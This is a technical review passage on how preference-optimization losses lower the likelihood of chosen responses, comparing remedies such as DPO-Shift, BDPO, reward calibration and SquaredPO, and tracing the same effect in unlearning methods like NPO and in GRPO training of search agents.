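An NLL term pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response but leaves DPO's push on the rejected response unchanged. Other remedies weaken that push. DPO weights the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses equally, and most of these remedies shift the balance toward the chosen response.

### DPO-Shift

Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1:

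loss = −ln σ(β × [chosen log-ratio − f × rejected log-ratio])

The parameters then move along g⁺ − f × g⁻, so the ratio of the weight on g⁺ to the weight on g⁻ is 1/f. The table shows the results for the earlier example, with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. Changes are in units of ηw.

| f | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
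| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 | +2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

A smaller f helps the chosen response but slows the growth of the margin. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. In the same units, one DPO-Shift step changes the chosen response's log-probability by (1 − f) × g⁺·g⁻ more than a DPO step does, and changes the margin by (1 − f) × (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²) more. They computed both differences for Llama 3 8B after SFT, on the UltraFeedback test set. The difference for the chosen response was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the difference for the margin was negative for 81.7%. For more than a quarter of pairs, the push on the rejected response was helping the chosen one, so weakening it would make the chosen response less likely than a DPO step would.

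The factor's effect also builds up over training. If both log-probabilities fall by another 100, DPO's margin stays the same, but with f = 0.95 the bracket in the DPO-Shift loss shrinks by 5, so a joint fall raises the loss. This may be why even f = 0.99 visibly shifted the chosen responses toward higher likelihoods.

The effect reverses when f is above 1. With f at 1.05, the same joint fall adds 5 to the bracket, so the model can lower its loss by making both responses less and less likely. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with this value, the model soon produced unreadable text. They suggest setting f separately for each pair, and above 1 only where the two gradients oppose each other, but they did not try this.

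Their main experiments trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B for one epoch. They tried ten fixed values of f, from 0.5 to 0.95, and six schedules in which f rose to 1 or fell from 1 during training. Smaller fixed values kept the chosen responses more likely but reduced the share of test pairs with a positive margin. At 0.9 and 0.95, that share was almost the same as with DPO. The table shows MT-Bench scores, judged by GPT-4o, for models trained on UltraFeedback.

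| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |
| f falling from 1 to 0.95 | 6.61 | 6.94 |

Making the chosen responses more likely did not reliably improve answers. At f = 0.95, DPO-Shift greatly reduced perplexity on the chosen test responses, but Llama scored slightly lower than with DPO and Qwen scored the same. Of the 16 settings, seven beat DPO for Llama and three for Qwen. These counts overstate the method's advantage because they compare many DPO-Shift settings with a single DPO run.

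DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO, where Llama 3.3 70B consistently preferred DPO-Shift's answers when f was close to 1. But Llama was also given a reference answer from the dataset and told to decide, among other things, which answer was closer to the reference in meaning. That favours a method designed to keep the dataset's chosen responses likely.

### Bounding the gain from suppression

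In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho and colleagues limit how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. Their method, Bounded DPO (BDPO), replaces that response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix(y⁻|x) = λ × π(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(y⁻|x)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Even if the trained model's probability for the rejected response drops to zero, the mixture retains a share 1 − λ of the reference probability. Suppression can therefore add at most ln(1/(1 − λ)) to the margin, which is 0.69 when λ is 0.5. In DPO it can add any amount.

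Write t⁺ and t⁻ for the two responses' probabilities divided by their reference probabilities. The margin in the BDPO loss becomes

bounded margin = ln t⁺ − ln(λ × t⁻ + 1 − λ)

The bounded margin starts at zero. If the loss on the pair never rises above its starting value, the margin can't become negative, so t⁺ can't drop below 1 − λ. With λ at 0.5, the chosen response can then lose at most half its probability. In the report's first worked example, DPO's loss is 0.095 whether the chosen response's probability halves or doubles. BDPO's loss with λ at 0.5 is 0.718 if the probability halves, slightly above its starting value, and 0.262 if it doubles.

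The guarantee covers a single pair trained alone. When training minimizes the average loss over many pairs, the loss on one pair can rise while the average falls, and the likelihood of that pair's chosen response can then drop below the floor.

Cho and colleagues also point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability stays finite, unlike DPO's. As with the theory of Yan and colleagues, that contrast depends on the choice of coordinates. What matters for the parameters is the weight on the rejected response's gradient:

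d⁻ = w × λt⁻ / (λt⁻ + 1 − λ)

where w is now β × σ(−β × bounded margin). The chosen response's gradient has weight w. With λ at 0.5, the ratio between the two weights starts at 2 and reaches 21 once the rejected response has 5% of its reference probability. A 100-token response gets there if its average log-probability per token drops by only 0.03. From then on, BDPO mostly pushes the chosen response up, much as an NLL term does. On a single pair, the two losses even have the same minimum, at which the model always writes the chosen response. One difference is that BDPO's push weakens as the chosen response becomes more likely, while an NLL term keeps its weight.

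In the 100-epoch run on a small part of UltraFeedback, BDPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The average KL divergence from the reference model was 177, lower than with DPO, DPOP or the NLL term. The BDPO model also solved X² + 3 = 12, though one step in its working was wrong.

In ordinary training runs, BDPO had the highest score in every comparison:

| Test and model | DPO | BDPO (λ = 0.5) |
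|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 25.25 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.73 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27.45 | 29.95 |

Each score comes from one run. The gain on GSM8K is 33 problems out of 1,319, or about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. The evidence for BDPO is stronger because it beat DPO at every λ tested on the small model. But without published likelihood curves for these runs, it's unclear whether the gains had anything to do with the chosen responses' likelihood.

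### Normalized and token-sparse updates

Yuan and colleagues propose two remedies based on their analysis of gradient entanglement, but tested neither. The first divides each gradient by its own length, which gives the update direction

g⁺/‖g⁺‖ − g⁻/‖g⁻‖

To a first approximation, the chosen response's log-probability then changes in proportion to ‖g⁺‖ × (1 − cosine), and the rejected one's in proportion to −‖g⁻‖ × (1 − cosine). The chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. In the running example, the changes are +0.33 and −0.50.

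Making the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses equal in length removes an imbalance that often lowers the chosen response's probability. It doesn't reduce interference from other pairs, and it requires computing the two gradients separately. It also changes the size of each training step, so developers would have to choose a new learning rate.

There is some indirect evidence that shifting the ratio helps. SPPO, an existing loss, penalises the squared distance of ln p from a large constant 1/β and that of ln q from −1/β. The ratio of its weights is

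(1/β − ln p) / (1/β + ln q)

If 1/β is 1,000 and the two log-probabilities are −90 and −100, the ratio is 1.21. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on TL;DR, SPPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, while DPO made both less likely.

Their second proposal aims to reduce the inner product between the gradients directly. Shared words contribute most of it, so the loss should compare only the tokens that distinguish the two responses. Each token gets a learned importance value u, and its log-ratio counts only if u reaches a threshold. A penalty on the number of tokens kept makes the selection sparse. A steep sigmoid would replace the hard threshold so that gradient descent can train the values.

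The model might select the wrong tokens, because it would learn the selection from the same loss. It could widen the margin by keeping the rejected tokens that are easiest to suppress, whether or not those tokens explain the preference. Saini et al. and Dutulescu et al. avoid this risk by choosing or weighting tokens with a separate rule.

### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues turn the disentanglement band into a training method that works with many existing losses. At each step, reward calibration compares the loss's current weight ratio r = d⁺/d⁻ with the middle of the band, r* = ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖. It then rescales the weights:

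a = √(r*/r)

new chosen weight = a × d⁺

new rejected weight = d⁻ / a

The new ratio is exactly r*. The loss value stays the same, and only the gradients change. For DPO in the running example, r is 1 and r* is 1.5, which gives weights of 1.22w and 0.82w. The chosen response's log-probability changes by +0.82 instead of −1, and the rejected one's by −1.22 instead of −4. This method also slows the margin's growth, from 3 to 2.04 per step.

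For DPO, the calibrated update has the same direction as the normalized update of Yuan and colleagues. It equals the normalized update multiplied by the geometric mean of the two gradient lengths, so it is on the same scale as DPO's own update.

Computing full gradients for each response would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues estimate their lengths from the output layer alone, or from the last adapter layers if training updates only small added matrices. On Mistral 7B, this estimate gave a band close to the one computed from all trained parameters. They also smooth both ratios over recent steps because single pairs give noisy estimates. The correction therefore suits the typical pair, and an unusual pair can still fall outside its own band.

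Calibration added little training time. Training rose from about 11 hours to 11.4 for Mistral 7B with adapters, and from about 50 minutes to 59 for Pythia 410M with full training. The amount of smoothing had little effect on benchmark scores. Across five smoothing settings for DPO on Pythia 2.8B, the average score on four benchmarks ranged from 28.43 to 28.95, compared with 26.91 without calibration.

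On the Pythia models and Mistral 7B, calibrated runs more often kept the chosen response's likelihood steady while the rejected response's fell, usually after a short initial phase. The effect on quality varied by model. Excluding the two apparently broken baselines, the average benchmark score on Mistral 7B changed by between −0.05 and +0.39 points.

Pythia 2.8B benefited most. Calibration raised DPO's score on the ARC science test from 34.04 to 37.12, and the calibrated model won 70.56% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with the uncalibrated one. However, Chen and colleagues trained this model with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, at least 200 times the rate for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, although all three used the same kind of adapters. The high rate may have made ordinary DPO damage the model unusually badly, so calibration had more damage to prevent.

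### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano and colleagues start one step further back, with the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. The KL penalty is one of a family of the form

Σ π_ref(y|x) × φ(t(y))

where t(y) is again the probability of response y divided by its reference probability, and φ is t ln t for KL. They identify two conditions that a replacement for φ should meet.

The first makes sure that the derivation still leads to a usable loss. DPO's derivation sets the marginal value of probability, now r(y) − β × φ′(t), equal for the chosen and rejected responses, which is valid only if both keep some probability. If the slope φ′ goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, a response with no probability would gain infinite marginal value from receiving a little, so no response ends up at zero. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

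loss = −ln σ(β × [φ′(t⁺) − φ′(t⁻)])

Earlier generalisations of DPO required φ to be convex, which means that its slope never decreases. Pipano and colleagues show that convexity is unnecessary.

The second condition, which concerns displacement, is that the minimum of φ must not lie below t = 1. KL violates this, which is why the optimal solutions in the lemmas can displace both responses. Meeting the condition removes the incentive for displacement but doesn't guarantee that every training step preserves the chosen response's probability.

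SquaredPO uses φ(t) = ½(ln t)², which has its minimum at t = 1 and the slope ln t / t. Its loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln t⁺ / t⁺ − ln t⁻ / t⁻])

Each log-ratio is now divided by t, which is the same as replacing β with β/t. If the chosen response loses half its probability, its effective β doubles, and if it loses 90%, its effective β is ten times as large. With the 90% loss, the bracket falls by 23.0, compared with 2.3 in DPO.

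The same division applies to the rejected response, and it makes the loss shrink quickly. With β at 0.01, the value Pipano and colleagues used on TL;DR, the loss falls to about 0.01 when the rejected response drops to 1% of its reference probability and the chosen response's probability hasn't changed. DPO reaches that loss only at a margin of about 460. SquaredPO therefore stops pushing on a pair after a small change. It also limits gains in the chosen response's probability, because ln t⁺ / t⁺ is largest when that response is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model.

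This fits the TL;DR results, in which SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but barely improved the summaries.

### Vision-language models

When a model is trained to answer questions about images, a drop in the likelihood of a correct chosen description may make it rely more on what usually appears in text and mention objects that aren't in the picture. *ACPO* (asymmetric constrained preference optimization) addresses this by scaling down only the rejected response's implicit reward. This resembles DPO-Shift, but the scaling adapts during training. In the InternVL3 experiments, it counteracted the decline in the chosen responses' rewards and generally improved results on hallucination tests.

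*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) blames easy negatives, which are rejected responses the model would rarely write. For a photo of a brown dog, "a spaceship" is an easy negative and "a black dog" is a hard one. DPO's weight w depends on how far the margin has moved from the reference model, not on how likely the rejected response is, so easy and hard negatives both start with a weight of β/2.

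The paper's remedy, cooling-weighted DPO, multiplies the rejected term by a weight based on that response's average log-probability per token. This greatly reduces the push on easy negatives, which already have low probability, while preserving most of it for hard ones. The weighting fits the squeezing account, in which pushing down an already unlikely token distorts the probabilities of other tokens the most. Before this stage, the method runs SFT with mild training against negatives to keep the model from becoming overconfident. The paper reports more stable training and higher win rates than with standard DPO.

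### How the methods compare

The table covers the methods designed for text. Sharpness-aware training, which also softens the push on the rejected response, is not included.

| Method | What it changes | Measured effect on chosen likelihood | Measured effect on quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Shift | Multiplies the rejected log-ratio by f | Higher than with DPO | MT-Bench score above DPO's in 10 of 32 runs | Smaller margin, and f needs tuning |
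| BDPO | Mixes the reference probability into the rejected term | Rises in a 100-epoch run | 1.6 to 2.5 points above DPO | Same training time as DPO |
| Normalized updates | Gives both gradients the same length | Not tested | Not tested | Separate gradients for each response |
| Token-sparse updates | Compares only selected tokens | Not tested | Not tested | Importance values to learn |
| Reward calibration | Rescales both weights to the middle of the band | Steadier in most runs | Near zero on most 7B runs, larger on Pythia 2.8B | About 4% more time with adapters, 18% with full training |
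| SquaredPO | Replaces the KL penalty | Falls less than with DPO after one epoch | About equal after one epoch, much better after four | Smaller change to the model |

DPO-Shift at f = 0.95 and SquaredPO after one epoch kept the chosen responses more likely without improving the answers. Reward calibration also had little effect on quality in most of the larger models.

Nearly all of these results come from the researchers who proposed the methods. Their models, datasets and benchmarks also differ too much to rank the methods by score. Yang and colleagues compared DPO-Shift only with DPO because testing other variants would have taken too much computing power. Cho and colleagues tested BDPO against seven other losses on their smallest model, but only three at 7 billion parameters.

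The comparisons also don't control for the size of the margin. Several of these methods slow the margin's growth, but stopping DPO early or lowering its learning rate would also limit it. Comparing models at the same margin on held-out pairs would show whether rebalancing the gradients preserves the chosen response's likelihood better than training less does.

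## The same effect in unlearning and reinforcement learning

Like DPO, unlearning and reinforcement learning lower the probability of particular texts. Unlearning does this to make a model forget private, copyrighted or dangerous material, and reinforcement learning does it to discourage wrong answers. Both methods can shift the lost probability to undesirable texts, and can also reduce the probability of texts that developers want to keep likely.

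### Gradient ascent and NPO

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses SFT. It minimises the log-probability of the unwanted text y:

gradient ascent loss = ln π(y|x)

This loss has no minimum because a log-probability can fall without limit. The weight on the text's gradient is always 1, no matter how unlikely the text becomes.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a gentler loss, NPO. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied refusals.) NPO is DPO with the chosen response removed and the loss rescaled by 2/β. If t is again the text's probability divided by its reference probability, then

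NPO loss = −(2/β) × ln σ(−β × ln t) = (2/β) × ln(1 + t^β)

Raising ln π(y|x) by a small amount raises t^β by β × t^β times that amount. The β cancels against the 2/β in front, which leaves this weight on the text's gradient:

weight = 2t^β / (1 + t^β)

At the start, t is 1, so the weight is 1, as in gradient ascent. As the text's probability falls toward zero, so do t^β and the weight. A smaller β delays this decline, and as β approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

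Suppose that β is 0.1 and that a step with a weight of 1 lowers the text's log-probability by 1. If the text's own gradient stays the same length, training proceeds as follows:

| Steps | Fall in log-probability, gradient ascent | Fall in log-probability, NPO | NPO weight by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 | 0.001 |

NPO's loss can't drop below zero, but the log-probability of the forgotten examples can still fall without limit, though ever more slowly. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, provided the forgotten examples have little in common. They show that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

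The push also fades more reliably in NPO than in DPO, because DPO's weight depends on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. If both lose 50 units of log-probability, the margin is still zero, and DPO pushes the rejected response down as hard as it did at the start. NPO's weight would have dropped to 0.013.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark built from question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. The task is to make a model forget some authors and still answer questions about the rest. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically. NPO was much more stable. At 10%, only NPO combined with SFT on the retained data made the model forget the authors convincingly while preserving most of its other abilities.

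*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) shows how abrupt the collapse can be. After 100 steps of gradient ascent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still produced about 87% of the planted test facts, about the same as after 100 steps of NPO. After 400 steps of gradient ascent, it produced none of them and failed every ordinary question in the test.

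### What models write in place of the forgotten text

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about a character's parents by repeating "always". After NPO, it answered fluently, but sometimes with the information it was supposed to forget. One original answer was that an author typically writes in English to reach a global audience, and after NPO the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability score of the original wording had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, so unlearning had succeeded by that measure.

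When DPO moves probability from the chosen response to a paraphrase of it, the change is harmless, but unlearning fails if probability moves from the unwanted text to a paraphrase, because the model can still produce the same content.

To see whether such cases were typical, Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. An AI judge rated the most likely answers as closest in meaning to the unwanted ones. Both gradient ascent and NPO initially made the most likely answers even more likely. Gradient ascent later damaged the model so badly that these answers became unlikely too, but they stayed likely under NPO.

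This seems to conflict with Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, in which paraphrases of the rejected response lost probability. The difference is probably due to the starting probabilities. A model that has memorised a text gives its tokens very high probabilities, and lowering the probability of the top option in a softmax makes all the others more likely. Rejected responses in DPO often start out unlikely, so making them less likely frees very little probability for their paraphrases.

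Li and colleagues address this by lowering the likelihood of the model's own most confident answers along with that of the original text. When Llama 3.1 8B had to forget 5% of the TOFU dataset, their method scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for a model retrained without the forgotten data. With 10% to forget, the gain over NPO was only 0.01, from 0.63 to 0.64.

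### Damage to other abilities

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-chat on questions about invented private information. The table covers gradient ascent and NPO, each combined with SFT on the data to be retained, and the paper's own method, ReLearn. ReLearn uses SFT to teach the model vague but relevant answers to the sensitive questions, without training the model to make any text less likely. It protects the retained data with both SFT and a KL penalty. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5.

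| Method | Sensitive facts forgotten | Other facts retained | Fluency, sensitive questions | Fluency, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 98% | 4.90 | 4.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 6% | 1.01 | 1.39 |
| NPO | 99% | 45% | 1.12 | 3.76 |
| ReLearn | 88% | 74% | 4.94 | 4.99 |

NPO's output on the sensitive questions was almost as garbled as gradient ascent's, so its fading weight doesn't guarantee readable text. NPO's results also depend heavily on the term that protects retained knowledge. When Xu and colleagues replaced the SFT term with a KL penalty on the retained data, NPO's fluency on the sensitive questions rose to 4.65, but the model forgot only 82% of the sensitive facts and retained 35% of the others.

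Unlearning also suppressed some facts without erasing them. Storing the models' parameters in a different 16-bit number format lowered the forgetting rate by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO.

The damage barely showed on general benchmarks. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 45.2% before unlearning to about 44% after either method. But when Li and colleagues made Zephyr 7B forget hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, NPO lowered MMLU from 58% to 44%. RMU, which alters the model's internal representations instead of suppressing particular texts, made the model forget roughly as much and kept MMLU at 55%.

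This contrast may be partly due to how close the retained knowledge is to the forgotten material, since MMLU includes biology and computer science but no questions about invented people. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows mathematically that, for gradient ascent in linear regression, the damage concentrates on examples similar to the forgotten one. Gradient entanglement in DPO works in a similar way.

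### Wrong answers in GRPO

GRPO also combines upward and downward pushes. During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program or another model gives each one a reward, often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. If c is the share of correct answers in the group, then

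advantage of a correct answer = √((1 − c) / c)

advantage of a wrong answer = −√(c / (1 − c))

If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. The advantages always add up to zero, so if the answers are equally long, the upward and downward pushes have the same total weight, as in DPO. A rare mistake on an easy question gets an especially strong downward push. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, the question has no effect on training.

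Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement in GRPO training in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They used three small models and mathematics problems, with eight answers to each problem. For each problem with both correct and incorrect answers, they took one GRPO step from the original parameters and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers.

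In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct answers to a substantial share of the problems became less likely. In two Qwen models, many correct answers became only slightly more likely. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. The term is broader than likelihood displacement in DPO because it includes correct answers that became slightly more likely.

Without the downward pushes on wrong answers, the likelihood of correct answers usually rose much more. But on some problems it rose less, so pushing down wrong answers can also help. The downward pushes helped overall in a full training run, where Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B averaged 41.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 39.8% without them.

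### The tokens responsible, and a correction

The likelihood of correct answers rose least on problems where the wrong answers were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. One wrong answer listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of that answer equally, including those in steps it shares with correct solutions.

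Deng and colleagues score each token of a wrong answer by its estimated effect on the correct ones:

score = Σ α × (h_correct · h_wrong)

The sum runs over all tokens of the correct answers, and h and α are the hidden embeddings and coefficients from the derivation of CHES. Unlike CHES, this score keeps the coefficients and is computed separately for each token. In the example, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" had high scores.

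Their correction, NTHR, reduces or removes the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the correct answers support one another. In the one-step test, removing the penalty from these tokens made the correct answers gain more likelihood on every problem, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks after full training.

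| Model | Before | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The averages give small tests as much weight as large ones. The 3B model's whole gain comes from the AMC competition problems, where accuracy rose from 35% to 47.5%. Judging by the scores, the set probably has 40 problems, which would make the gain five more correct answers. The same model did slightly worse on two of the larger benchmarks. The one-step test's evidence that NTHR reduces displacement is therefore stronger than the benchmark evidence that it improves reasoning.

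### Collapse in models that use search

Displacement appears to be more serious when a model works in several rounds with a tool. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, an overlapping group, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. They describe three phases in a run with plain GRPO:

1. At first, rewards rose but the likelihood of correct responses hardly changed.
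2. From about step 60 to step 120, that likelihood fell slowly while rewards kept rising.
3. After step 120, it fell sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training collapsed.

All four models tested collapsed within 300 steps. The responses didn't get longer before the collapse, and the share of valid searches hardly changed, but the models' predictions became much less certain.

Deng and colleagues identify two causes. First, wrong responses often begin well. By step 140, about 60% of them started with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalised that search anyway. Second, search results differ from the model's own writing, so the model gives lower probabilities to whatever it writes after them. Unlikely tokens have larger gradients, which strengthen the side effects and make the correct responses even less likely, a loop that Deng and colleagues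 call a death spiral.

*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also finds that GRPO penalises correct intermediate steps in search tasks. It reports that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. Advantages sum to zero within each group of answers, so the imbalance presumably arises because wrong responses contain more tokens.

Deng and colleagues add a penalty, LLDS, to stop the decline. It resembles DPOP, but applies only to responses with a non-negative advantage in which a search query or other action has become less likely than under the previous version of the model. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a weight of 0.2 kept training stable. The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

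| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The GRPO figures are for the best version of each model before it collapsed, so much of the gain may come from training for longer. The experiment is good evidence that preventing the decline prevents the collapse, but weaker evidence that displacement started the collapse, because LLDS also limits how fast the model can change. Other researchers blame the collapse on differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model on them.

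Deng and colleagues note that PPO is more stable on these tasks. One plausible reason is that PPO trains a second model to estimate how promising a partial response is, so a good search can get credit even if the final answer is wrong.

### Is the effect milder than in DPO?

GRPO involves the same softmax and shared representations as DPO, and Ren analyses both methods in one framework. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer can therefore also lower the probability of a correct one that resembles it. Answers to the same question from the same model usually resemble each other, so training on fresh samples doesn't remove this cause of displacement.

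Sampling fresh responses weakens the downward push on rare texts. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.10 appears 0.8 times on average in a group of eight samples. Once its probability drops to 0.001, it appears in fewer than one group in a hundred. DPO and NPO train on the same text on every pass through the data, however unlikely it has become. Pushing down such unlikely tokens causes the most squeezing.

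The reward is also a check that DPO lacks. If DPO moves probability to a bad response that nobody labelled, the loss doesn't reflect it. In GRPO, the model will start to write that response, and later updates will make it less likely if its reward is low. This fits with Wang and colleagues' finding that downward pushes mostly offset upward ones in GRPO but steer the model by themselves in NPO. The check depends on how well the reward identifies bad responses, though. In the search experiments, rewards kept rising for about 60 steps while the correct responses were already losing likelihood.

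GRPO's clipping limits the push within each batch. With the usual setting of 0.2, a wrong answer's token stops receiving a downward push once it has lost 20% of its probability since the batch was generated. But the limit resets with each batch, and it doesn't stop a push on one answer from lowering the probability of another. Clipping didn't affect the one-step measurements, because the model hadn't yet changed since generating the answers.

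A fall in the likelihood of a particular correct text can also be harmless in GRPO. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found that the log-probability of reference programs fell after GRPO in all nine settings it compared, by 0.005 to 0.058 per token. A fall of 0.058 per token makes a 100-token program about 330 times less likely. Yet larger falls went with larger gains in the chance that at least one of several sampled programs was correct. The reference programs were not the model's own answers, so the model may have found other solutions.

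On short mathematics problems, the effect looks milder in GRPO than in DPO. Many correct answers still gain likelihood, though slowly, and the models improve. But in long tasks with tools, one penalty covers many correct steps, and the damage can build up until training fails. None of these experiments trained the same model on the same questions with both DPO and GRPO, so we don't know how much fresh samples, rewards and clipping each contribute to the difference.
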